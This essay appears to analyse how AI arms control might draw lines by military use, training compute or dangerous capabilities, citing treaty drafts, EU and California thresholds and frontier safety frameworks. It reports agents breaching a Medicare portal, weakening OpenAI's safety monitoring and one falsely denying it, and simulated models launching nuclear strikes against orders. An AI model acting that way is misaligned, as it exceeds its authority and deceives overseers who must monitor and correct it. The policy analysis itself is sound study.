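The legal question is whether the Pentagon may punish or exclude a supplier in this way, but the facts of the case are more interesting to an arms control negotiator. Anthropic and the Pentagon had a written contract, a common language and a shared legal system, all of which two rival governments would lack. They still disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude from an overseas operation that was under way at the time.

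The case also involved a technical way to enforce a line based on use. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that prevent it from doing certain tasks, and Stanciuc reports that these had more than once blocked requests from government users. The court's majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. A government that objects this strongly to a domestic company's restrictions seems unlikely to accept similar ones under a treaty with its main rival. It might be more willing to accept them because the treaty would bind the rival too, but the security problem would remain, since a restriction that can block a forbidden task may also block a permitted one during a war.

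The ban on Claude draws the line by use. The D.C. Circuit noted in April that defence contractors could still use Claude on work for other clients. An engineer may therefore have to stop using Claude when switching from an airline's project to the air force's.

OpenAI instead reached an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work and published three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI says the agreement has more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's. The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had offered the public no proof. A rival state would face much the same lack of proof, although it could also use espionage to look for it.

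### Danger before there is a purpose

Even if everyone could easily tell which AI was military, a line between military and civilian use would still leave out most of the risk of losing control of AI.

After pre-training a model and before selling it, a developer usually tests it and uses it internally to write code or run experiments. A dangerous model can already do damage during this period, when only the developer is using it. If the developer then sells it as an office assistant, the model may never have a military use. A treaty that restrained only military AI would never apply to such a model.

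Even for civilian AI, the law covers little of what happens inside a laboratory. The AI Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. Lawyers can argue about when internal use counts as going into service, but a legislator who wanted to address the danger inside a laboratory would have to write a rule about laboratories. Distinguishing military from civilian purposes would not help.

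OpenAI's own disclosures suggest that the problem starts on the civilian side. By mid-October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In two later cases, described in ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it.

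The developer was a private company, the portal held health insurance data, and the agents weakened the company's own monitoring. A definition of military AI stretched far enough to cover any of this would also cover nearly all commercial AI.

These cases may reveal little about catastrophic risk. Australia's prime minister called the Medicare breach unacceptable but its direct effects minor. OpenAI thought the agents that weakened its monitoring might have been too persistent in finishing their tasks, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. Cutting a corner to finish a task is less serious than resisting developers for months, and nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI permanently lost the ability to stop its systems. The count of 19 incidents is also hard to interpret without knowing how many millions of tasks the agents completed or how many incidents OpenAI missed.

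The cases show that agents can act outside their instructions in ordinary commercial work, sometimes against the systems meant to monitor them. A boundary that exempts commercial work would not cover such incidents. The cases do not show that military AI is safer. Armed forces would probably classify similar incidents, so the public record would lean towards companies even if accidents were equally common in both settings.

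### Narrow rules that governments can agree on

The case for drawing the line by use is stronger when the use is narrow. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) accept that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible because the technology is so widely available, but they think states could still prohibit or regulate particular uses. In their reading of the history, agreements work better when the line is simple enough for everyone to remember, as with the bans on poison gas and on lasers designed to blind people permanently. States must also be able to keep to the rule in wartime. Early limits on submarine warfare and aerial bombing broke down partly because crews could not follow them in practice.

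The clearest example for AI comes from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not depend on a definition of AI. It also required almost no concession from either government, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision.

The simple model of restraint from earlier used invented numbers, with a loss of 100 from catastrophe and an ordinary advantage worth 5. If a rule lets a state keep 98% of that advantage, the state gives up only 0.1, so the rule is worth having if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than one in a thousand. A broad limit on AI would have to lower the probability by much more, because the state would give up more of its advantage. Two governments that disagree about nearly everything else may still both think it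 likely that a rule will bring a small benefit, which is enough when they give up so little.

Some evidence suggests that the benefit is real. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which five commercially or openly available language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All showed some tendency to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. In later simulations with 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. The models in both experiments are now old, and simulated crises are very different from real military command. But a rule about nuclear decisions is designed for this kind of failure, and it applies to both military and commercial models.

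A broader commitment followed in November 2026, after Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The only detailed account comes from a television interview with the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent insisted that the commitment had nothing to do with competition. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. In this respect, the commitment is the kind of bargain that the dividing line is supposed to make possible, in which two countries accept restraint in one area while they compete in all others.

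It is less clear what the two leaders agreed to. Bessent described it in at least two ways: that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The first would cover a drone choosing its route, while the second might cover very little. "Involved" is also a weak word. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes three arrangements in American policy:

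- With a human in the loop, a weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon selects targets itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- With a human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without further intervention.

American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" for all of these weapons, and a commander can satisfy this by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy the weapon. So a general who orders an operation and then leaves every later decision to AI has, in one sense, been involved. Scharre and Lamberth warn that ambiguous agreements risk a slide towards widespread use, and their warning applies rather well to this policy.

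Multilateral talks have moved more slowly. At a UN arms conference in Geneva in November 2026, governments agreed to begin developing rules for autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a slower path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. The slow progress is not surprising, because a government that gives up machine control over nuclear launch loses little, whereas one that gives up autonomous drones may lose battles, especially when an enemy jams the radio links that remotely piloted drones need.

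Compliance with any of these rules would be hard to check. An outsider can photograph a missile silo but cannot easily see whether an officer weighed an AI's recommendation or approved it in two seconds. Drones with and without a human in the loop may differ only in their software. But narrow use rules stay relevant longer than limits based on computing power, which become outdated as algorithms improve. "A human decides on nuclear use" means the same thing whether the model took 10^24 operations to train or 10^28.

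### A compute limit for the military only

One way to combine the two ideas is to limit the computing power in military systems and leave commercial AI unrestricted. This is politically attractive because AI companies would have little reason to fight such a limit, and governments would not have to choose between security and economic growth. It also sounds easier to check than a promise about human involvement, since chips are physical objects. Whether it would do any good depends on which computing power the limit covers.

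If the limit covered all the training compute behind any model the armed forces use, the United States would have to take the largest commercial models off GenAI.mil, while banks, insurance companies and the military's own suppliers could keep using them. An army might accept this disadvantage if its rival did the same, but either side could quickly reverse the decision by copying a commercial model onto a military network. The temptation would be greatest in a crisis, when the other side would have the least time to notice.

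A limit that instead covered only training that the armed forces carry out or pay for would be easy to comply with, but it would restrict almost nothing. ChatBIT's military training was tiny compared with the training of Llama 2, which Meta trained on about 2 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. If we assume that each of ChatBIT's 100,000 military records had 500 tokens, one pass through them would involve 50 million. Because the model is the same size in both cases, the military share of the training computation would be about one part in 40,000. A limit low enough to cover that share would also cover a student's project.

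A third, more promising version would limit inference compute in military systems. The chips inside a drone or missile are part of the weapon, so an agreement could restrict how much computing power each weapon carries. This might slow an arms race in autonomous weapons, although the limit would become less effective as smaller models keep improving. It would be much harder to apply to planning, intelligence or cyberattacks, which run in data centres. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, two of the largest commercial cloud providers, are among the seven firms that the Pentagon approved for its classified networks. To measure how much of a cloud provider's computing serves the military, an inspector would need to see much of what the provider does for its other customers.

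None of the three versions would limit a commercial laboratory training the largest model in the world. They might even push dangerous work towards such laboratories, because an army barred from running an experiment could pay a company to run it as civilian research. A military-only limit therefore puts the restriction in the wrong place to prevent loss of control, though it has some promise against arms races in weapons that carry their own chips.

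### Which risks a use line reaches

Drawing the line by use works best when the harm lies in the use itself. An AI that orders a nuclear launch is dangerous because of its place in the chain of command, and a fairly crude program in that position could be as dangerous as a highly capable one. Much the same is true of weapons that select their own targets, and of opposing automated systems that escalate a border incident before anyone can intervene. A use-based line also suits mass surveillance of a country's own citizens, although this is more a matter for domestic law because one government has little reason to negotiate limits on another's power over its own population.

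Rules on military use can also reduce loss-of-control risk a little. Keeping AI out of nuclear command removes one of the worst kinds of access a misbehaving system could have, wherever the system came from and whether or not its developers understood it. But these rules don't cover civilian uses, through which an AI system can gain access to power grids, banks, laboratories and the computers used to train its successors.

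Separating military from civilian use does even less to address the fear that a rival will become dominant. If a company automates AI research and its government later takes over the results, the work is civilian until the takeover, which is when it matters most. A government that worries about this will want to know what is happening in its rival's largest data centres, whoever owns them and whatever they are for.

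## Drawing the line by training compute

A compute threshold applies to any model whose training took more than a stated number of FLOP, whoever trained it and whatever it is for. Regulators who use one do not have to distinguish an army's AI from a bank's, and they can apply the rule before a model exists. Lawmakers in the EU and California use compute thresholds to decide which developers must report to them. A draft treaty would use much lower thresholds to ban large training runs.

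### Counting the operations

For most language models, two numbers are enough for a rough estimate: *N*, the number of parameters (the adjustable connection strengths inside the model), and *D*, the number of tokens in the training data. The usual formula is

training compute ≈ 6*ND*.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. To process a token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

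6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is well above the European Union's line of 10^25 and well below California's line of 10^26. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates a similar figure, 3.8 × 10^25, for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters.

The other method calculates training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of top speed they reach. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, training the model above would take 19,000 chips ten weeks, and longer in practice because chips don't run at full speed all the time.

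The two methods agree fairly well. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, found that their estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 across 23 models. An error of that size hardly matters when the legal thresholds are ten times apart, unless a model is close to one. Epoch AI estimates that the French model Mistral Large and a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco each used 1.1 × 10^25 operations in training, so a small downward correction would take either out of the EU's category.

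Deciding which operations to count is harder than counting them. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and the generation of synthetic data (training material that other models write). Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training. They noted that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and that developers repeat it so often that measuring it each time would be impractical. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, later recommended counting everything that directly updates the final model's parameters, with specific exceptions. One reason to reconsider was DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that works through problems step by step before answering. About 20% of its training compute came after pre-training.

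### What each threshold triggers

| Rule | Line in FLOP | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer tells the government about its training plans, its security and its safety test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The developer notifies the Commission, tests the model, reduces systemic risks, reports serious incidents and protects the model from theft | Enforceable since August 2026 |
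| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The developer publishes safety information and reports critical incidents, with extra duties if its revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| Superintelligence treaty draft (2025) | 10^22 | The developer needs advance approval and accepts monitoring | Proposal |
| Same draft, for further training of an existing model | 10^23 | Ban | Proposal |
| Same draft, for any training run | 10^24 | Ban | Proposal |

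The domestic rules do not cap training compute. A company may train a model with 10^27 FLOP in California or France as long as it meets its obligations. The thresholds mainly determine which companies should report to the government.

Compute thresholds do apply to developers earlier than rules about use. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. Erben and colleagues think a developer would usually know this one to three weeks before the main pre-training run begins, because spending that much on chips takes planning. The authorities may therefore hear about a model before anyone can use it, though they will learn little about its dangers because it doesn't yet exist.

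On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a far stricter limit. The treaty draft, written by researchers at MIRI, the institute that criticised the MAIM deterrence scheme, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold. Training the 400-billion-parameter model would take 36 times that much compute. Even some models trained with fairly little compute would be illegal to train again, including DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B,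 at about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models, but the treaty would ban long further training to stop developers from making them much more capable.

### Why the treaty draft settles for compute

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they limit training compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A limit on abilities would often take effect only once the dangerous model existed, and governments would then have to control everything people did with it. The draft avoids this by stopping the training. They think controls on the use of trained models would have to be more invasive than limits on training.

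The draft's definition of superintelligence covers any AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Banning such an AI is understandable, but no inspector could safely test for that capability. Two governments can at least calculate a FLOP count in the same way. To prevent one obvious dispute, the draft specifies how to count operations performed at different levels of numerical precision.

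Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Numerical limits do prevent some disputes over wording, but the comparison makes compute look like a slightly better measure than it is. The treaty set out to limit the size of explosions, which kilotons measure directly. FLOPs measure the computation used to train a model, and two models trained with the same amount can have quite different abilities.

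The draft acknowledges this and sets a low figure partly because of uncertainty about where the danger begins. It also restricts research into better algorithms and lets officials change the thresholds, because developers are expected to get more out of each operation over time. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the coalition's governing council, initially just the United States and China, approved it.

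### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler make a more modest case for compute, as the best available way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They say tests of a model's abilities are a better guide to its danger, but these are expensive and need a trained model. The number of users matters too, but nobody knows it until after release. A developer can estimate compute while still planning the training run, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check the figure without seeing how the model works.

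A compute threshold is also hard to evade without ending up with a less capable model. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's training compute and how well it predicts text, and models that predict text better tend to be more capable. A developer who uses less compute to stay below the threshold will therefore usually produce a weaker model, which largely achieves the regulator's aim.

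A high compute threshold also benefits small developers. Training compute costs money, so the companies that cross the threshold can afford the paperwork, while university groups and start-ups are exempt. If all developers had to run capability tests instead, even small ones would have to pay for testing just to show that their models were harmless.

The weak point of a compute threshold is the link between compute and danger. Erben and colleagues report that pre-training compute is closely related to how well a model predicts the next token, but only weakly related to average performance across many tasks, and that it does not reliably predict performance on any single task. A large training run is a decent sign that a model will be good at many things, but it does not reliably show which ones. This matters because the worry is often about single abilities, such as breaking into computers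 or deceiving a supervisor.

For this reason, Heim and Koessler want crossing the line to lead to notification and testing, and they want the safety measures a developer must take to depend on the test results rather than on compute alone. They would allow precautions based on compute if the authorities can lift them once tests show they are unnecessary.

Their case therefore supports the EU's rule much better than it supports the treaty draft's ban. When a filter like the EU's catches a harmless video generator, the developer loses some time and money on reports and tests, whereas a ban would keep everyone from having the product. Scher and colleagues can reply that missing a superintelligence would be incomparably worse than losing any number of harmless products. This is a reasonable argument for a low limit if one shares their view of the danger, but it has little to do with how accurately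 compute identifies dangerous models.

### How many models cross the line

A filter is useful only if it leaves a manageable number of models to examine. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reported about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26. It also forecast how many there would be by the end of 2028.

| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% interval |
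|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, running total at the end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26, running total at the end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, new models per year | 14–16 | 6–35 |

To get these figures, Kumar and Manning projected the total computing power available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold each year. This growth rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, and they admit that the weights are subjective. They assumed that 40% of the computing power would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this share between large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023.

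A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) separately forecast around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A regulator can't get an exact count from either forecast, because some of the models will never be on sale in Europe and both forecasts leave out models that companies keep to themselves, which may include the most dangerous ones. But in both forecasts, a fixed threshold catches more models every year.

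Epoch AI's published list names 33 models at or above 10^25 and another 22 that might be. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the true number is certainly higher by now. Outsiders know little about how much compute these models used. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative. It inferred some of the others from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tried on models whose compute was known. A rival government would have to start from estimates like these and add any intelligence it could gather.

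The growing numbers have led to an argument in Europe about raising the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 because they thought the existing threshold caught too many older models that probably posed no systemic risk. They wanted regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

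The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among those priorities. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models seemed likely to cross the threshold within months. A summary of the European Union's July amendments to the AI Act lists delays for high-risk systems and a ban on some sexual imagery, but no new compute threshold.

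Commercial interests are easy to see in this debate. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral's two listed models took 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A line at 10^26 would exempt both, while at least two American models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok-3, would stay above it. Erben and colleagues reached a position similar to the French and German one on technical grounds, so the commercial interest doesn't make that position wrong. But any threshold will help some companies more than others, and a threshold negotiated in a treaty would also help some countries more than others.

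Staffing is a better argument for a higher line. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its new powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is about one person for each of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, but each person would have four or five models to cover if the number were 165, Kumar and Manning's median. Raising the line to 10^26 would help only for a while. Epoch AI forecasts that about 30 models will be above it by the start of 2027, which is already more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues had in mind.

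A relative threshold would avoid this by moving with the largest training run. In Kumar and Manning's version, a model counts if its training took at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. This would catch 14–16 models a year, while the 165 for a fixed line is a running total, so the gap is smaller than it first appears. Over four years the relative line would catch about 60 models, though most of them would drop out again. If the largest run grows four- or fivefold a year, a model at the top falls below the line after about a year and a half.

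A model does not become safer when the threshold rises above it. Its dangers may matter less once society has adapted or better models are available to defend against them, but steadily raising the threshold assumes that this will happen. A relative threshold would also work poorly as a treaty limit, because everybody else's limit would rise whenever somebody trained a larger model. The parties would also have to know the size of the largest training run in the world, which a rival could be keeping secret.

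### Computing longer at the time of use

A trained model can perform better by using more inference compute on each task, whether it reasons at greater length or produces many answers and picks the best. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the upper end, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's threshold, would perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP, which is California's threshold.

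DeepSeek-R1 roughly fits this prediction. Scher and colleagues described it in 2025 as close to the frontier, although its training compute was less than half the EU's threshold. The European Commission can still classify such a model as a systemic risk. That power is a sensible safeguard for a regulator, but a treaty between rivals could hardly let one side add models to its coverage at will.

Simple arithmetic shows who would gain from this substitution. Running a model takes about 2*N* operations per token, since there is no need to adjust the parameters. Suppose a smaller model has 125 billion parameters and 4.8 trillion training tokens, so that its training takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth as much as the 400-billion-parameter model. Suppose also that it can match the larger model by writing 30,000 tokens per answer instead of 1,000. (These numbers are invented, and the trick works much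 better for tasks such as programming, where the model can check its own work.)

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| Compute per answer | 8 × 10^14 | 7.5 × 10^15 |
| Above the EU's line? | Yes | No |

Each answer from the smaller model takes about nine times as much compute as one from the larger model. After roughly five billion answers, the extra inference has used up all the compute the developer saved on training. A company that answers a billion questions a day would reach that point in five days, so it would rather train the larger model. A secret project that needs ten million very good answers would use only about 0.2% of the compute saved.

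A training limit is therefore easier to get around for a small, concentrated project than for a mass-market product, which is the opposite of what the negotiators would want. The advantage is smaller for a project to automate AI research, because thousands of agents running continuously produce many tokens. But a government that believed the project would decide the balance of power might be willing to pay for the electricity.

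Inference can also feed back into training. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that taught itself the board game Go, spent about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP searching for each good move and only about 10^11 learning from it, so counting the search raises the total more than 500-fold. Erben and colleagues include the search, because the moves were useful mainly to the system that produced them. They would exclude reusable synthetic data, because producing it does not directly update the final model's parameters and other models could learn from it just as well. If a treaty followed their advice, a laboratory could use a very large existing model to generate training data for a small one, and the small model's total would omit the compute behind much of its ability.

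Inference also makes cheating harder to detect. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute. But Epoch AI did not use test scores to estimate the compute behind OpenAI's o1 and o3, because those models do so much of their computation while answering. A suspiciously good result could come from an undeclared training run or from an accurately declared model that reasons for a long time before answering.

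### Specialised models below the line

Some models are dangerous because they are very good at one thing. Epoch AI searched for biology models above the EU's line of 10^25 FLOP and found none, so a model that could help design a dangerous virus would very probably fall below it. Heim and Koessler accept that compute thresholds miss some such models. The revoked American order set a separate line of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general one.

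That solution requires someone to decide what a model is for, or at least what its data are about. This is easier with gene sequences than with most kinds of data. No data set for deception or long-term planning is as easy to recognise, and the data that make a model good at cyberattacks look much like the data that make it good at programming.

A small amount of extra training can also change what a general model does. Erben and colleagues give the example of Tülu 405B, an open-weight model that its developers refined using pairs of better and worse answers. This took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, nearly 100,000 times less than the original training and too little for any plausible compute threshold to cover. The model's average test score rose only from 58.2 to 61.2, but Erben and colleagues warn that similar techniques can greatly improve particular abilities, including some that matter for systemic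 risk.

These gaps matter most for misuse, where one person with one specialised tool may be enough to cause harm. They matter less for loss of control, at least in its severe form, because a system that resists its developers for months probably needs to be good at many things, and broad ability is what training compute tracks best. A compute line is therefore better suited to the risk that rival states might agree about than to many of the risks that domestic regulators also have to cover.

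### A count that ignores purpose

All 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from companies, and most are ordinary commercial products. They include chatbots, three video generators and Aramco's model. Some also have military customers. For example, versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok are on the Pentagon's platform. A model's training compute doesn't depend on who uses it or for what, so a line at 10^25 FLOP treats a film-maker's tool and an attempt to automate AI research alike if their training runs are the same size.

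A compute threshold applies regardless of who trains a model or for what purpose, which helps in a negotiation. The parties don't have to argue about whether a laboratory is really civilian, and a government can't avoid the threshold by moving a project from a ministry to a company.

Under the treaty draft, unauthorised training above its limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This spares inspectors from having to prove intent, but the assumption is false for most such training so far, which has aimed at selling subscriptions. The draft softens the rule by letting the treaty's technical body approve larger runs for safe activities such as self-driving cars and medical technology. These exceptions again require someone to judge purpose by establishing that a supposedly medical model really is one, and a general model trained for a hospital could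 do many other things.

The draft would leave armed forces more freedom than its severity suggests. Developers would not have to report training that uses less than 10^22 FLOP. By the 6*ND formula, that is enough to train an existing 400-billion-parameter model on about 4 billion more tokens. That is about 80 times the rough estimate given earlier for ChatBIT, the Chinese military tool. Above the threshold, an army would have to give the treaty's staff supervised access to its training data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Few defence ministries would show their reconnaissance photographs to a rival's inspectors, so most military adaptation would probably stay just below the threshold. Anyone who wanted to improve a model's dangerous skills could use the same allowance, and refining Tülu would have used a twentieth of it.

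A cap at 10^24 would let a state keep nearly all the advantage it gets from today's models but very little of what it would have got from better ones. In the first example of the simple model of restraint, a state acting alone had to keep more than 60% of its ordinary advantage. A government might accept the cap if it thinks companies and armies have barely begun to use the models they already have. If it expects most of the benefit to come from models nobody has trained yet, it would expect to keep well under 60%, and would want either a much higher cap or a line based on what a model can do.

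## Drawing the line by what a model can do

A capability threshold applies once a model can do a stated dangerous thing, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, regardless of who owns the model or how much compute was used to train it. The main working examples are frontier safety frameworks, company policies in which a developer names the abilities it fears and describes what it will do if a model acquires them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had published one since a 2024 summit in Seoul. Regulators already rely on these documents. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework, although nobody yet knows what a court would count as a breach.

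A line based on what a model can do tracks the danger more directly than one based on a count of operations. But each capability is still dual use. For example, the ability to find a hole in a bank's software helps an attacker exploit it and also helps the bank close it.

### From a feared event to a safeguard

Anthropic's treatment of new biological and chemical weapons shows how a developer turns a fear into a rule, starting with a threat scenario. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities wants to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as Covid-19. Anthropic thinks a shortage of experts is the main thing stopping such a team today.

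The developer then turns the scenario into a capability threshold. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise", so that the team could do from start to finish what would require one of perhaps a few hundred specialists if only the best AI models of 2023 were available. The fixed date is sensible, because a developer that compared each model with the previous one might never see a change large enough to count.

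Evaluators can't directly test whether a model helps people design a weapon without asking them to design one, so they use a stand-in task. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic gave participants a 16-hour task with a scenario involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth metals. Graders scored the reports participants wrote with the model's help.

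Evaluators also have to bring out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation, because a determined attacker would do the same. They give the model tools, let it reason at length or try many times, and test versions without safeguards. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), biosecurity specialists tested several versions of one OpenAI model, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards. Evaluators can easily elicit too little. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step.

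Somebody then has to judge the results, which were mixed for Mythos 5.2. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days. The equivalent figure for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, was 8.4 days. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes these results and agrees with the decision, but calls such assessments a matter of "vibes". He also asks what higher score would have reversed the decision, which is a good question because the published threshold doesn't specify a score.

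Once a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing safeguards to more topics. These safeguards include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), controls on who gets exemptions, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model.

Two governments would have to agree on four things to share a capability threshold: the scenario, the test that stands in for it, how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, and how to interpret an ambiguous result.

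### Which thresholds the models have reached

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has thresholds called critical capability levels. The table lists the thresholds whose wording is most relevant to rival states.

| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Developer's latest judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use one | Treated as reached |
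| Anthropic: novel chemical and biological weapons | Stand in for scarce world-class experts | Not reached |
| Anthropic: automated research | Replace the company's whole research staff, or double the pace of AI progress | Not reached, but outsiders dispute this |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Risk low, after an earlier rating of very low |
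| OpenAI: cybersecurity, Critical level | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | Reached in September 2026 |

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Only Astra reached High for AI self-improvement.

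The threshold for misaligned AI is the one that most closely addresses loss of control, and it depends only partly on capability. Anthropic applies it to systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets, so a company could cross it by giving an existing model more permissions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the company raised its risk rating because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

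Anthropic also changed what it commits to do at a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy, from 2023, promised a pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional promise. It argued that a developer who stops alone lets those with the weakest protections set the pace. It now promises to delay, if necessary, when it clearly leads or when every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures. Neither condition covers a close race against a rival whose precautions are unknown, which is roughly how Washington and Beijing see their own competition.

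Thresholds can also turn out to be too low. Hickey proposed that states forbid models that can replicate themselves. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for much the same ability. In 2024 the company changed it to a checkpoint that prompts more testing, because it had decided that the ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not require stronger safeguards. A company can make that correction quickly, but parties to a treaty would need a procedure for it, and each would suspect the others' motives for proposing the change.

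### Finding flaws to fix or to exploit

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), expert-led tests had found that Astra could find unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and build working exploits for them. OpenAI then released the model with stronger safeguards.

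Defenders want almost the same skill. They can't repair a flaw they don't know about, and a working exploit is often the quickest way to convince a software maker that a flaw is serious. So the test that reveals the danger also measures how useful the product is to the people who protect hospitals and power grids.

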